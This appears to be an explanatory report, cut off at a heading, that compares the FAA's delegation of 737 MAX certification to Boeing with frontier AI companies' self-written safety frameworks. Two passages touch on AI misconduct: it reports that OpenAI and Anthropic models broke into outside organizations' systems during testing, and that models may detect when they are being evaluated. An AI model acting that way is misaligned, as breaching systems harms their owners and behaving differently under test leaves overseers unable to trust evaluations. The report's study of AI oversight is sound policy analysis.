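# Delegated self-certification failures and voluntary safety frameworks for frontier AI

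## Delegated certification, voluntary AI frameworks and the argument that links them

In delegated certification, a regulator authorizes others, often the manufacturer's own employees, to make safety findings in its name. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses it to approve aircraft designs. The practice drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, because Boeing employees had made many of the findings behind the aircraft's approval.

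Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish voluntary safety frameworks that state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Each company writes its own framework, runs most of the tests and decides whether to release the model. Critics argue that safety checks weaken under schedule and commercial pressure when the maker runs them, and they cite the 737 MAX, the Therac-25 radiation machine and the Deepwater Horizon oil well blowout as precedents.

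### Four ways to check a product

Certification is a formal finding, by or on behalf of an authority, that a product meets set safety requirements. It requires gathering evidence, such as flight tests or clinical trials, and judging whether that evidence is good enough. The maker nearly always gathers most of the evidence, since it has the product, the engineers and the test equipment. Certification arrangements differ mainly in who judges the evidence.

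Traditionally, a regulator decides whether a product can be sold. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, describe this as licensing, or prior approval, in which a firm must get permission before it sells. The regulator may first test the product, inspect the factory or review the firm's plan for managing risks. For medicines, the drug company runs the trials and a government agency rules on the results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that approval before sale became mandatory only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, in which a medicine killed more than 100 people.

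A regulator can instead delegate the judging to the maker's own staff. The FAA's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program lets a company run a unit of authorized representatives. The company pays them, but they legally act for the FAA, and the aircraft still receives a government certificate. Newspapers and several writers on AI call this "self-certification", which makes it easy to confuse with a maker simply vouching for its own product.

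A government can also delegate the judging to an outside body that neither makes the product nor belongs to the government. In the European Union, the maker of a high-risk product must use a "notified body", an accredited third party that reviews the design, runs tests and issues reports. Clark and Hadfield cite a similar program for medical devices, in which Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States all accept one private audit of a manufacturer and then audit the auditors. By August 2018 it covered 2,711 manufacturers, up from 222 at the start of 2017. But outside bodies can also judge badly. Clark and Hadfield give the example of credit rating agencies, private firms that grade bonds, which switched in the 1970s from charging investors to charging the bonds' issuers. In 2008 the agencies had to cut whole classes of mortgage securities from the top grade to junk almost overnight.

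Finally, the maker can declare its own product safe, which is self-certification in the strict sense. Many goods carry the EU's CE mark on that basis. Brundage and colleagues explain that the manufacturer must still test against common European standards, keep detailed technical records and accept legal responsibility, while the authorities spot-check products and can order recalls or fines. A voluntary AI safety framework is closest to this kind of declaration, except that the company also writes the standard it measures itself against.

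In aviation, a type certificate covers an aircraft's design, while the FAA issues an airworthiness certificate for a single aircraft when it matches the approved design and is in condition to fly safely. The 737 MAX's fault was in its design, so the faulty software would have been in every aircraft even if Boeing had built each one perfectly and inspectors had checked each one thoroughly. The type certificate is the closer match for AI, since every copy of a model is identical. But companies keep changing a model and the software around it after release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

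### The three disasters

Boeing put larger engines on the 737 than the airframe was designed for, and added flight-control software called MCAS to correct the change in handling. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, faulty sensor data caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed.

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited sold in the 1980s. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses, and several of them died. The company had left out the hardware safety devices used on earlier models and relied on software instead.

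On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst up from a well that the Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The rig exploded and 11 workers died. The people in charge had misread a pressure test of the well's seal. The federal agency that regulated offshore safety also collected the government's revenue from drilling.

Only the 737 MAX involved delegated certification. The makers of the Therac-25 and the operators of the Gulf well made their safety judgments as ordinary companies under a regulator. Those two cases are evidence about how pressure affects a company's judgment, but weak evidence about delegation.

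### What a voluntary safety framework contains

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research organization. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which compares all twelve for the organization SaferAI, describes the core of a good framework as an if-then rule. If a measure of the model's dangerous abilities reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a set level too. If the company cannot get them there, it should stop developing or deploying the model until it can.

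The "if" half is a capability threshold. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has four such thresholds. One concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns AI that automates research, and Anthropic would count it as crossed if, for instance, automation plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI describes two levels that it uses across its risk areas. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model with Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it added "tracked" levels in certain domains.

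To test a model, Google DeepMind starts with what it calls early-warning evaluations, then identifies risks systematically, analyzes what the model can do and determines explicitly whether the risk is acceptable. These steps are less definite than a crash test. Anthropic concedes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks developers for a strong written argument that a model is safe. It publishes its own arguments as Risk Reports. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) defends eight claims about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may realize they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review.

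The "then" half consists of safeguards. For the first weapons threshold, Anthropic promises classifiers (programs that screen out dangerous requests and answers), access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the defenses, and security against theft of the model. OpenAI commits to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. They must be in place before deployment for a High model and during development for a Critical one. Anthropic separates the steps it will take regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious list for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone.

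Last, somebody has to make the final decision. At OpenAI, the company's leadership does so after receiving recommendations on safeguards from the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders that oversees the *Preparedness Framework*. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies leave it unclear who has the final say or a veto. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Across all 65 criteria, scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The scores are based on companies' written policies and on criteria that SaferAI staff largely designed, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so they are a poor guide to how careful any company is today. They do show that the policies contained few commitments an outsider could hold the companies to.

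The frameworks are also not entirely voluntary. California's SB-53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, though each developer still writes its own. The law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a month after announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, August 7, 2026) based this conclusion on expert assessments and internal evaluations run over several days in early August. OpenAI's rule was cautious, because failing to exclude the danger was enough to trigger a response. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity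 risk in upcoming model Astra*, August 2026). On September 1, it classed Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). On September 3, it began releasing the model to a limited set of organizations (*GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). It kept the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, September 2026).

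So the threshold did change what OpenAI did. It is harder to say whether the safeguards were good enough, because OpenAI judged them sufficient itself and wanted to release the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, tested a pre-release version (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, The Next Web, September 2026), but no outside body had to approve the threshold, the safeguards or the release date.

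Anthropic has assessed its own work on smaller matters in the same way. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it built an automated system, compared it with its own bounty results and declared the goal met in October. The company may well be right. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no outside order or incident had forced it to, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. In the same announcement its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a law that would let regulators block a release.

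### From the 737 MAX to AI

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield cited the 737 MAX in 2020, three years before Anthropic published the first voluntary safety framework. They asked how governments could regulate AI when companies had most of the money and expertise, and they looked at earlier cases in which private parties had done a regulator's work. They identified two failures, Boeing and the credit rating agencies. They concluded that governments come under intense pressure to hand regulatory duties to industry, even where lives are at stake, and that any such scheme fails without adequate public oversight and funding for it.

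Clark and Hadfield proposed that governments set the safety outcomes, license competing private regulators and require every company to buy the services of one. With such a system, Boeing might have spun out a safety firm under FAA supervision, with a goal such as guaranteeing that typical pilots could learn a new aircraft within a day of study. That firm would have had a reason to examine MCAS and test it with real pilots, and its staff would not have answered to managers who wanted the aircraft qualified quickly. But a firm that depended on Boeing's fees would have had its own conflict of interest, as the rating agencies did. Clark and Hadfield recognize this risk and say governments must test the private regulators' results and be able to revoke their licenses.

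In January 2026, when AI companies already had voluntary safety frameworks, Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, not all of whom endorse every claim, objected to companies "grading their own homework". They use the 737 MAX as one of several warnings from other industries. They write that Boeing's authorized representatives reported undue pressure from management and that managers often overruled technical experts who raised concerns. They conclude that delegating certification to the company under examination creates a dangerous conflict of interest, and that an auditor without its own technical expertise becomes a rubber stamp. They want independent auditors with deep access to AI companies' confidential information. Several of the co-authors work for organizations that test AI systems or other products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and would presumably get some of that work.

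Brundage and colleagues also call commercial aviation's safety record exceptional, which complicates the simple version of the argument. Flying was very safe for many years while the FAA relied on company employees, so delegation alone cannot explain the crashes. Something must have changed in how Boeing or the FAA used it.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, offered an explanation in September. They took their title from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Normalization of deviance is her term for the process by which an organization comes to treat departures from its safety norms as normal because no disaster has followed. It needs no villains. The managers who approved the *Challenger* launch sincerely believed that it was safe. Barkett and colleagues compare *Challenger*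 with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the 737 MAX, and find four mechanisms at work:

1. *Production pressure.* Deadlines and competition make safety work look like friction, until the people who urge caution have to prove that a launch is dangerous. At NASA the burden had once been on those who wanted to fly.
2. *False assurance from prior success.* People treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. Shuttle engineers had seen erosion in the booster seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the next approval easier. Barkett and colleagues think each AI model that a company releases without catastrophe has the same effect.
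3. *Structural secrecy.* Division of labor and reporting lines keep safety information from the people who could act on it, though nobody sets out to hide anything. At Three Mile Island operators handled routine anomalies informally and did not report them. In AI companies, researchers may document a dangerous behavior and have no authority to change the release.
4. *Erosion of independent oversight.* Regulator and industry grow comfortable with each other. At the FAA, managers overruled their own engineers' concerns about the 737 MAX. AI companies define, carry out and enforce their own frameworks.

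The historical half of this argument is much better supported than the half about AI. Barkett and colleagues cite four works to show that the burden of proof has already flipped at AI companies, as it did at NASA, but three of them date from 2014 to 2018, before any company had a framework that could erode. The Astra episode suggests otherwise, at least at the testing stage. Barkett and colleagues chose disasters with thorough records, which they say establish "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure". They also concede that the departures of safety researchers and the repeated revisions of company policies would look much the same if the companies were learning as they went. To tell the difference, they suggest checking whether revisions follow new safety information or competitors' moves.

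Hadfield had used Boeing to make the opposite point in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), written in August after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into outside organizations' systems during testing. If Boeing found a structural problem in a test aircraft, they argue, it would not be the only one deciding whether the aircraft was ready to fly. Boeing was an example of failed oversight in Hadfield's 2020 paper, and here it is an example of the kind of oversight AI lacks. The two uses are compatible because the FAA supervised Boeing badly but had the power to refuse a certificate and to ground the fleet. Freedman, who heads the policy organization Fathom, and Hadfield want Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, which would set up independent verification organizations, government-licensed private bodies that would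 check AI companies' safety claims.

### The argument in steps

None of these authors sets out the critics' argument as a list, but it is roughly as follows. Each step ends with a reference to the section or sections that test it.

1. Before the past disasters, the maker or operator largely judged the safety of its own work. (*How the FAA let Boeing employees certify the 737 MAX*)
2. Pressure from schedules, costs and investors weakened that judgment, and companies explained away the first signs of trouble. (*How schedule and cost pressure changes safety analysis*; *How makers respond to the first accident reports*; *When a company's priorities shift toward finance*)
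3. The regulator did not make up for this, because it was too close to the industry. (*Regulators that also promote the industry*)
4. Frontier AI companies judge their own models under similar pressure, and it is already weakening their rules. (*Companies rewriting their own safety rules*)
5. No difference between AI and the older industries is big enough to break the comparison. (*What it means that frontier AI has no certifying regulator*; *Other limits of the comparison*)
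6. An independent check would hold up better than the company's own. (*Whether reforms restored independent oversight*; *Outside auditors for AI companies*)

Conclusion: frontier AI companies should not have the last word on whether their models are safe, and an independent body should check them. (*What the comparison supports*)

This is an argument from analogy, so its conclusion would be only probable even if all its premises were true. It also combines a diagnosis with a remedy. Someone could accept all its claims about Boeing and AI companies but reasonably reject the conclusion because they doubt that outside auditors would do better. The best evidence for that doubt is the rating agencies, an example Clark and Hadfield themselves raise.

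The two arrangements also differ in who writes the requirements. Boeing's representatives applied the FAA's requirements in the FAA's name, while an AI company applies requirements that it wrote. Barkett and colleagues call the FAA's arrangement with Boeing self-certification and say that the same thing is now the default for frontier AI. Critics can argue that if manufacturers' checks failed even with a regulator behind them, AI is worse off than aviation was. Defenders of the frameworks can reply that the failure was partly the FAA's, because it trusted its delegates too much, and that a separate argument is needed for an industry without such a regulator.

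## How the FAA let Boeing employees certify the 737 MAX

The FAA has relied on company employees to help approve aircraft for more than 50 years. But in the decade before the MAX, it began letting manufacturers choose which employees would represent it, put managers between those employees and its own experts, and handed over more of the work.

The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, in which Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others handed over an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The report harshly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA. The inspector general's office of the FAA's parent department published a timeline of the certification (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020) and an audit in February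 2021.

### Who chose the representatives

Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers to act on its behalf. Some were consultants and others worked for manufacturers, but each dealt regularly with an FAA contact who oversaw the work.

The FAA established the ODA program in 2005 and finished implementing it in 2009. Under ODA, the FAA approves a company, which then appoints its own authorized representatives. Boeing chose and managed about 1,500 of them. Boeing managers and advisers now stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly because the FAA wanted fewer inquiries from individual representatives. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an independent panel the FAA commissioned after the crashes, found that representatives could contact the FAA's Boeing office only with technical questions about methods the FAA had already documented. The panel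 thought this kept them from raising concerns freely.

One engineer who had worked at Boeing under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihoods if they did not decide as the FAA would. The engineer believed this check had disappeared, but it may never have been very strong. The House committee describes a case under the older system in which the FAA took more than three years after its first concerns about a representative to refuse to renew the appointment. Boeing paid its own engineers under both systems, so the conflict of interest predated ODA. ODA removed the personal appointment and the direct line to the FAA that had partly offset that conflict.

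### What the FAA handed over

The maker must show that its aircraft complies with the regulations, and the FAA must find that it does. When authorized representatives make that finding, the FAA reviews their work according to risk. The FAA meant Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) to cover well-understood, low-risk designs so that its own engineers could focus on anything new or critical to safety.

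The FAA divides the work into certification plans, each setting out how the maker will show that part of the aircraft complies. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 plans to Boeing, or 32%. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The Joint Authorities panel puts the starting share at about 40%, but also found that the FAA delegated more plans as the project went on. According to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, the delegated plans included those for flight controls and the stabilizer, which covered MCAS. The panel found that the FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents and later delegated those too.

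A regulator can reasonably delegate more as it comes to understand a design, but MCAS was new and the FAA did not understand it well. The panel said the FAA could not independently assess whether Boeing had handled the system adequately.

For the MAX, the 87% of certification plans that the FAA delegated to Boeing is a better figure than the popular claim that Boeing certified 96% of its own work. The closest official figure to that claim is 94%, from FAA data for 2018. This is the share of certification activities that four American aircraft manufacturers, taken together, approved for their own aircraft. It doesn't describe Boeing alone, and it doesn't cover the MAX, which the FAA had approved the year before. It also counts every activity equally, so a routine finding about a minor part could count as much as one about flight controls.

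Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* cites a 2013 government report that found people outside the FAA were already carrying out over 90% of certification tasks. We can infer little about safety from the share of tasks a regulator delegates unless we also know which tasks it kept and whether it had the staff to check the rest.

### Staffing and pressure

The FAA's Boeing office had between 42 and 47 people. The Joint Authorities panel counted 45, of whom 24 were engineers and only six senior engineers. The inspector general's 2020 timeline lists 42, including 23 engineers and three inspectors. The 2021 audit counted 47, including 25 engineers and technical project managers, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. By any of these counts, there were at least 60 Boeing representatives for each FAA engineer in the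 office.

That ratio overstates the mismatch somewhat, because FAA staff in other offices also worked on the MAX, including the test pilots who flew it. But engineers in the FAA's Boeing office had to do their own certification work as well as supervise Boeing's, and the office had only two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft program. Some of them were new engineers with little airworthiness experience. Brookings points out that the FAA also struggled to recruit and keep engineers because companies like Boeing paid more.

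In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its employees who served as FAA representatives, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. More than 520 people took part, and 39% of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure. Of those, 80% had experienced it in more than one situation. Separately, 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents named heavy workloads, schedules and their "dual role" as company experts and FAA representatives among the causes.

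The committee describes the 39% in one place as people who believed they had experienced undue pressure, and in another as people who perceived "potential" undue pressure. The weaker description is safer to rely on. People can perceive pressure and resist it, and the results do not show how many findings changed because of it. The results also cover Boeing's representatives in general, not only those on the MAX.

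If Boeing had about 1,500 representatives at the time, roughly a third answered the survey. Unhappy representatives may have been more likely to respond, or more afraid to. Even if none of those who didn't answer had felt pressure, about 200 representatives, or roughly one in seven, had perceived it. When the committee asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the survey, he replied that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. Respondents could know how to report it and still be afraid to, as 29% were.

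### When FAA engineers objected

The FAA's own engineers sometimes identified a problem, but their managers overruled them. The House committee documents three such cases, only one of which concerns the MAX.

That case began with the cable that moves the rudder. If an engine breaks apart in flight, fragments can cut through the controls. This happened to a United Airlines DC-10 in 1989, and 112 people died in the crash landing. In 1997 the FAA told Boeing that the 737's protection against this would have to be reviewed if Boeing later added new engines or more thrust. The MAX had larger engines, but in 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show compliance without redesigning anything. At least six FAA specialists refused to agree.

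The FAA convened an oversight board, which appointed a panel of experts. In January 2017 the panel concluded that the managers' method did not meet the regulation's minimum level of safety, and the board agreed. The responsible manager replied that everyone had followed the rules and procedures, and closed the issue. At least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, had recommended otherwise. The FAA approved the MAX in March.

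The other two cases involved Boeing's 787 Dreamliner. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who also sat on the rudder cable board, testified that an FAA engineer had proposed a steel container around the aircraft's lithium batteries in case they caught fire. Managers did not support the proposal and left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who decided no container was needed. In January 2013, two batteries failed, producing fire and smoke. The FAA grounded the fleet and then required a steel container.

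Later, Boeing removed copper foil that protected the 787's wings from lightning. It had built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before it got the FAA's approval. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on February 22, 2019, because its experts thought it made lightning more likely to ignite the fuel. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later.

These disputes show that keeping a decision inside the FAA did not guarantee that its technical experts would make it. None of the disputes caused the MAX crashes, however, and managers have the right to overrule their engineers, who can be too cautious. Boeing did not deliver any of the altered 787s until the FAA had approved them.

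The inspector general had also warned about the ODA program. In November 2011 the office reported that the FAA had not adequately trained its engineers for their new enforcement duties, and that some FAA offices were failing to deal with representatives who performed poorly. In October 2015 it reported that the FAA had no comprehensive way to decide how many people it needed to oversee the program. It also found that many of the problems FAA staff caught were minor, such as paperwork errors, and had no direct bearing on the loss of critical systems.

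The FAA already had more specific grounds for concern about Boeing's representatives. In December 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of enforcement cases. FAA investigations had found that Boeing employees who should have represented the FAA had represented Boeing instead. The settlement required the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA unit to stop advocating for the company. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, unions for the FAA's staff warned against plans to move effort from checking designs before approval to auditing them afterward. Unions have an interest in keeping their members' work, but the danger they described was real, because an audit months after approval would find a faulty design on aircraft already carrying passengers.

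### Following the process

Surprisingly, the Department of Transportation OIG concluded in its 2021 audit that the FAA and Boeing had "followed the established certification process". But it also found that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first crash, and that the structure of Boeing's ODA unit did not ensure that its members were independent enough.

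Following the established process evidently did not ensure that the FAA received everything it needed. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), the inspector general's earlier timeline showed that Boeing had not submitted certification documents on changes to MCAS that had greatly increased the system's power to push the nose down. The Senate Commerce Committee also reported that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed an inspector general's review of the crashes, so the auditors may not have had a complete record.

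Still, the finding supports the critics' argument more than a finding of widespread rule-breaking would have. Representatives could know about a worrying test result and not tell the FAA, because no specific rule required them to report it. If Boeing had broken the rules, the obvious remedy would be better enforcement, and the case would tell us little about companies that follow their rules. The House committee concluded that if an aircraft can comply with the regulations and crash twice in five months, the regulatory system is flawed.

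A defender of delegation can reply that the rules were at fault. The 2021 audit found that FAA guidance did not adequately address new technology in existing aircraft models. The FAA could fix that and still let manufacturers do the checking. The committee's senior Republicans took a similar view in 2020, saying in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737* that the FAA had followed its process but had based decisions on assumptions that it and Boeing must now reexamine.

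Both explanations are probably right, since the audit supports each. Better guidance would have directed attention to how MCAS affected the rest of the aircraft, but someone would still have had to tell the FAA what the tests had found.

### The case for delegation

The FAA cannot build an engineering staff equal to Boeing's. Certifying the 787 took the FAA 200,000 hours, according to Boeing's chief engineer on that aircraft, which is about a hundred years of work for one full-time employee. The people who best understand a new flight-control system are usually the ones who designed it. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reason, and Brookings describes delegation by other American regulators, such as an Agriculture Department rule that gives slaughterhouse employees some hog inspection work.

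The Secretary of Transportation set up the Special Committee to Review the Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Certification Process after the crashes. Its report (2020) included a section on the benefits of delegation. The committee also asked a wide range of experts whether the FAA would have examined the MAX more closely as an entirely new aircraft than as a modified 737, and they consistently said no. A Boeing engineer who worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect" in a letter to the Senate. In his view, the easier route of certifying it as a modified 737 had let Boeing avoid modern safety requirements.

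Brookings points out that Boeing cut corners despite what some economists would call a strong incentive to be careful. They would argue that an aircraft maker that skimps on safety usually suffers for it, because crashes tend to happen soon after a mistake and investigators work out who made it.

The strongest evidence for delegation is the safety record, but that record mainly reflects the system that preceded ODA. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death while flying more than 10 million flights a year, and most of the aircraft in service then had designs that the FAA approved before 2009. The House committee notes that Boeing developed both the 787 and the MAX under ODA, and the FAA had to ground both. Two aircraft from one company are too few to prove that ODA made designs less safe.

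Supporters of delegation argue convincingly that the FAA needs Boeing's engineers, but that doesn't mean Boeing should appoint them or filter what they tell the FAA. Under the older system, the FAA used much of the same expertise without letting Boeing do either.

### Why the checks missed the problem

Three features of the arrangement would be dangerous in any industry. The first is dual loyalty, since the authorized representatives acted for the FAA but were Boeing employees. When Boeing wanted to exempt the MAX from a newer rule on how aircraft alert their crews, an internal presentation listed what the team would need, including help from finance staff with "how to structure our cost story" and support for the exemption from the authorized representatives. The presentation treated the representatives as colleagues to win over. The FAA accepted the argument that compliance would be impractical.

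Boeing also held nearly all the information. When it introduced the MAX to FAA officials in May 2012, two lines in its 482 slides mentioned MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Later that year, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA eventually knew about the test, but Boeing never told the agency.

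Finally, the FAA knew mostly what Boeing told it. In 2016 a representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the question, decided that the system violated no requirement and made minor adjustments. The FAA never heard about the question. The same year, Boeing redesigned MCAS to make it more powerful. The FAA's Boeing office, which had delegated the system to the company, learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The FAA was partly at fault, since its test pilots knew about the redesign from flight tests and did not tell the other offices.

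Fixing the first problem would not necessarily fix the other two. An examiner not employed by Boeing would have had no reason to protect its schedule, but would still have known little about MCAS unless Boeing disclosed it. To do better than the FAA did, an outside examiner would also need the right to demand test results the company had not offered, and enough expertise to know which ones to ask for.

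## How schedule and cost pressure changes safety analysis

When aircraft engineers design a new system, they estimate how much harm a failure would do and use that estimate to decide how much protection the system needs. Boeing had promised its customers cheap pilot training, and its own engineers based their estimate for MCAS on assumptions consistent with that promise.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) quotes the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, blaming pressure "to compete with Airbus and deliver profits for Wall Street". The engineers' own records are better evidence than this politician's summary, because the engineers wrote down their reasons before anyone had died.

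### The promise of no simulator training

In 2011 Boeing faced a new, more fuel-efficient Airbus, the A320neo, and believed it had no time to design a competing aircraft from scratch. It decided to put bigger engines on the existing 737. As Barkett and colleagues point out, this was faster and cheaper, and it let Boeing certify the new plane, the 737 MAX, as a variant of an aircraft that airlines already flew.

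Airlines also wanted their 737 pilots to switch to the MAX with little extra training. The FAA divides this "differences training" into five levels. Level A can mean reading a bulletin, Level B a lecture or computer course with a test, and Level E time in a full flight simulator or an aircraft. Boeing made Level B the maximum for the MAX. In July 2014 it announced that pilots would not need a simulator course, although the FAA did not make even a provisional decision until August 2016. A senior employee had warned colleagues that March that a higher level would have "very severe consequences" for the program.

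After that, any feature that made the MAX different from older 737s could threaten the promise. In 2013 an engineer suggested adding synthetic airspeed, a computed figure that pilots can compare with the measured speed. Boeing had already put it on the 787. Managers rejected it because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training. The year before, Boeing had cut 2,000 hours from avionics regression testing, which checks that changes have not broken something that used to work. The cut is evidence of pressure, but it isn't clear that those hours would have exposed the fault in MCAS.

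Boeing added MCAS because it had decided to keep the old airframe. The 737 sits low, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher up, which tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. In one certification test, a tight turn at high speed, pilots felt the control column slacken when regulations required a smooth response. Small metal vanes on the wings did not solve the problem, so Boeing turned to software that moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

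In May 2013 Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, listed a side effect of MCAS among the risks to Level B training. A few weeks later, a group of employees discussed what to call the system and recorded the problem as "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". An authorized representative agreed with their decision to keep calling it MCAS inside Boeing and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an older system that also moves the stabilizer.

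Boeing's description of MCAS as part of the speed trim system passed because it was technically accurate. The House committee accepts that it was accurate, and that no senior officials attended the meeting. Boeing says that it repeatedly named MCAS to regulators and called it new. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification that would rarely activate, and that the FAA therefore did not look at it closely. The Joint Authorities panel thought that if the FAA's specialists had understood MCAS, they would probably have required an "issue paper", the FAA's way of working through an unusual design question. The MAX had 88 issue papers, none of them specifically about MCAS.

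### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing first designed MCAS to work only at higher speeds, in conditions that airline passengers would almost never experience. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly close to a stall at lower speeds. On March 30, 2016, Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, approved a version that worked at low speeds too and could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees.

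Boeing made this change to meet the FAA's stall requirements, and the committee's evidence of a cost motive is weaker here than for training. Still, the MAX was a year from approval, and changing software was presumably much quicker than changing the airframe.

About three hours after the redesign was approved, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, writing that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed on the basis of this description, which fitted the old version of MCAS better than the new one. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign.

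Boeing says it told regulators many times that the design had changed, but the Joint Authorities panel found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or preliminary safety assessment to cover the low-speed function. After the first crash, the FAA's Boeing office reviewed the MCAS paperwork and found gaps in what Boeing had provided, but its draft report, which the FAA never finalized, identified no "noncompliances". By that standard, a company could let its safety paperwork fall behind its design and still comply with the rules.

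### One sensor and the hazard rating

MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. The MAX had two of these sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. The sensors stick out of the fuselage, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. Bloomberg counted at least 140 cases of damage on American aircraft since the early 1990s.

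Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS for the KC-46, a refueling tanker for the US Air Force. It used at least two sensors, had less power to push the nose down and could move the stabilizer only once per activation. Pilots could also stop it by pulling back on the controls.

Boeing's rating of the danger explains why the FAA did not object to the single sensor. Aviation engineers class a failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A catastrophic failure would be expected to kill several people, and under FAA guidance no single component should be able to cause one. The committee quotes this from guidance on smaller aircraft, but the same principle applies to airliners. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation below catastrophic, at a level that did not require a backup sensor.

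Boeing saved little on hardware by using one sensor for MCAS, because the second was already on the aircraft. But a two-sensor design needs a rule for what happens when the sensors disagree, and probably an alert telling pilots that MCAS has switched itself off. In 2014 a Boeing employee worried that other new alerts would endanger Level B training, and Boeing had already dropped the idea of a separate warning light for MCAS. It's plausible that the goal of limiting training to Level B also counted against using a second sensor, but this is an inference.

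In December 2015, an engineer who was also an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, another engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack data were wrong. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it kept activating on both flights that crashed.

Teal told the committee that when he approved MCAS, he did not know that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. Boeing later gave him restricted stock, partly for keeping the program on schedule. His answer makes it less likely that he deliberately traded safety for money, because he would have needed to know those facts to do so.

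### Four seconds or ten

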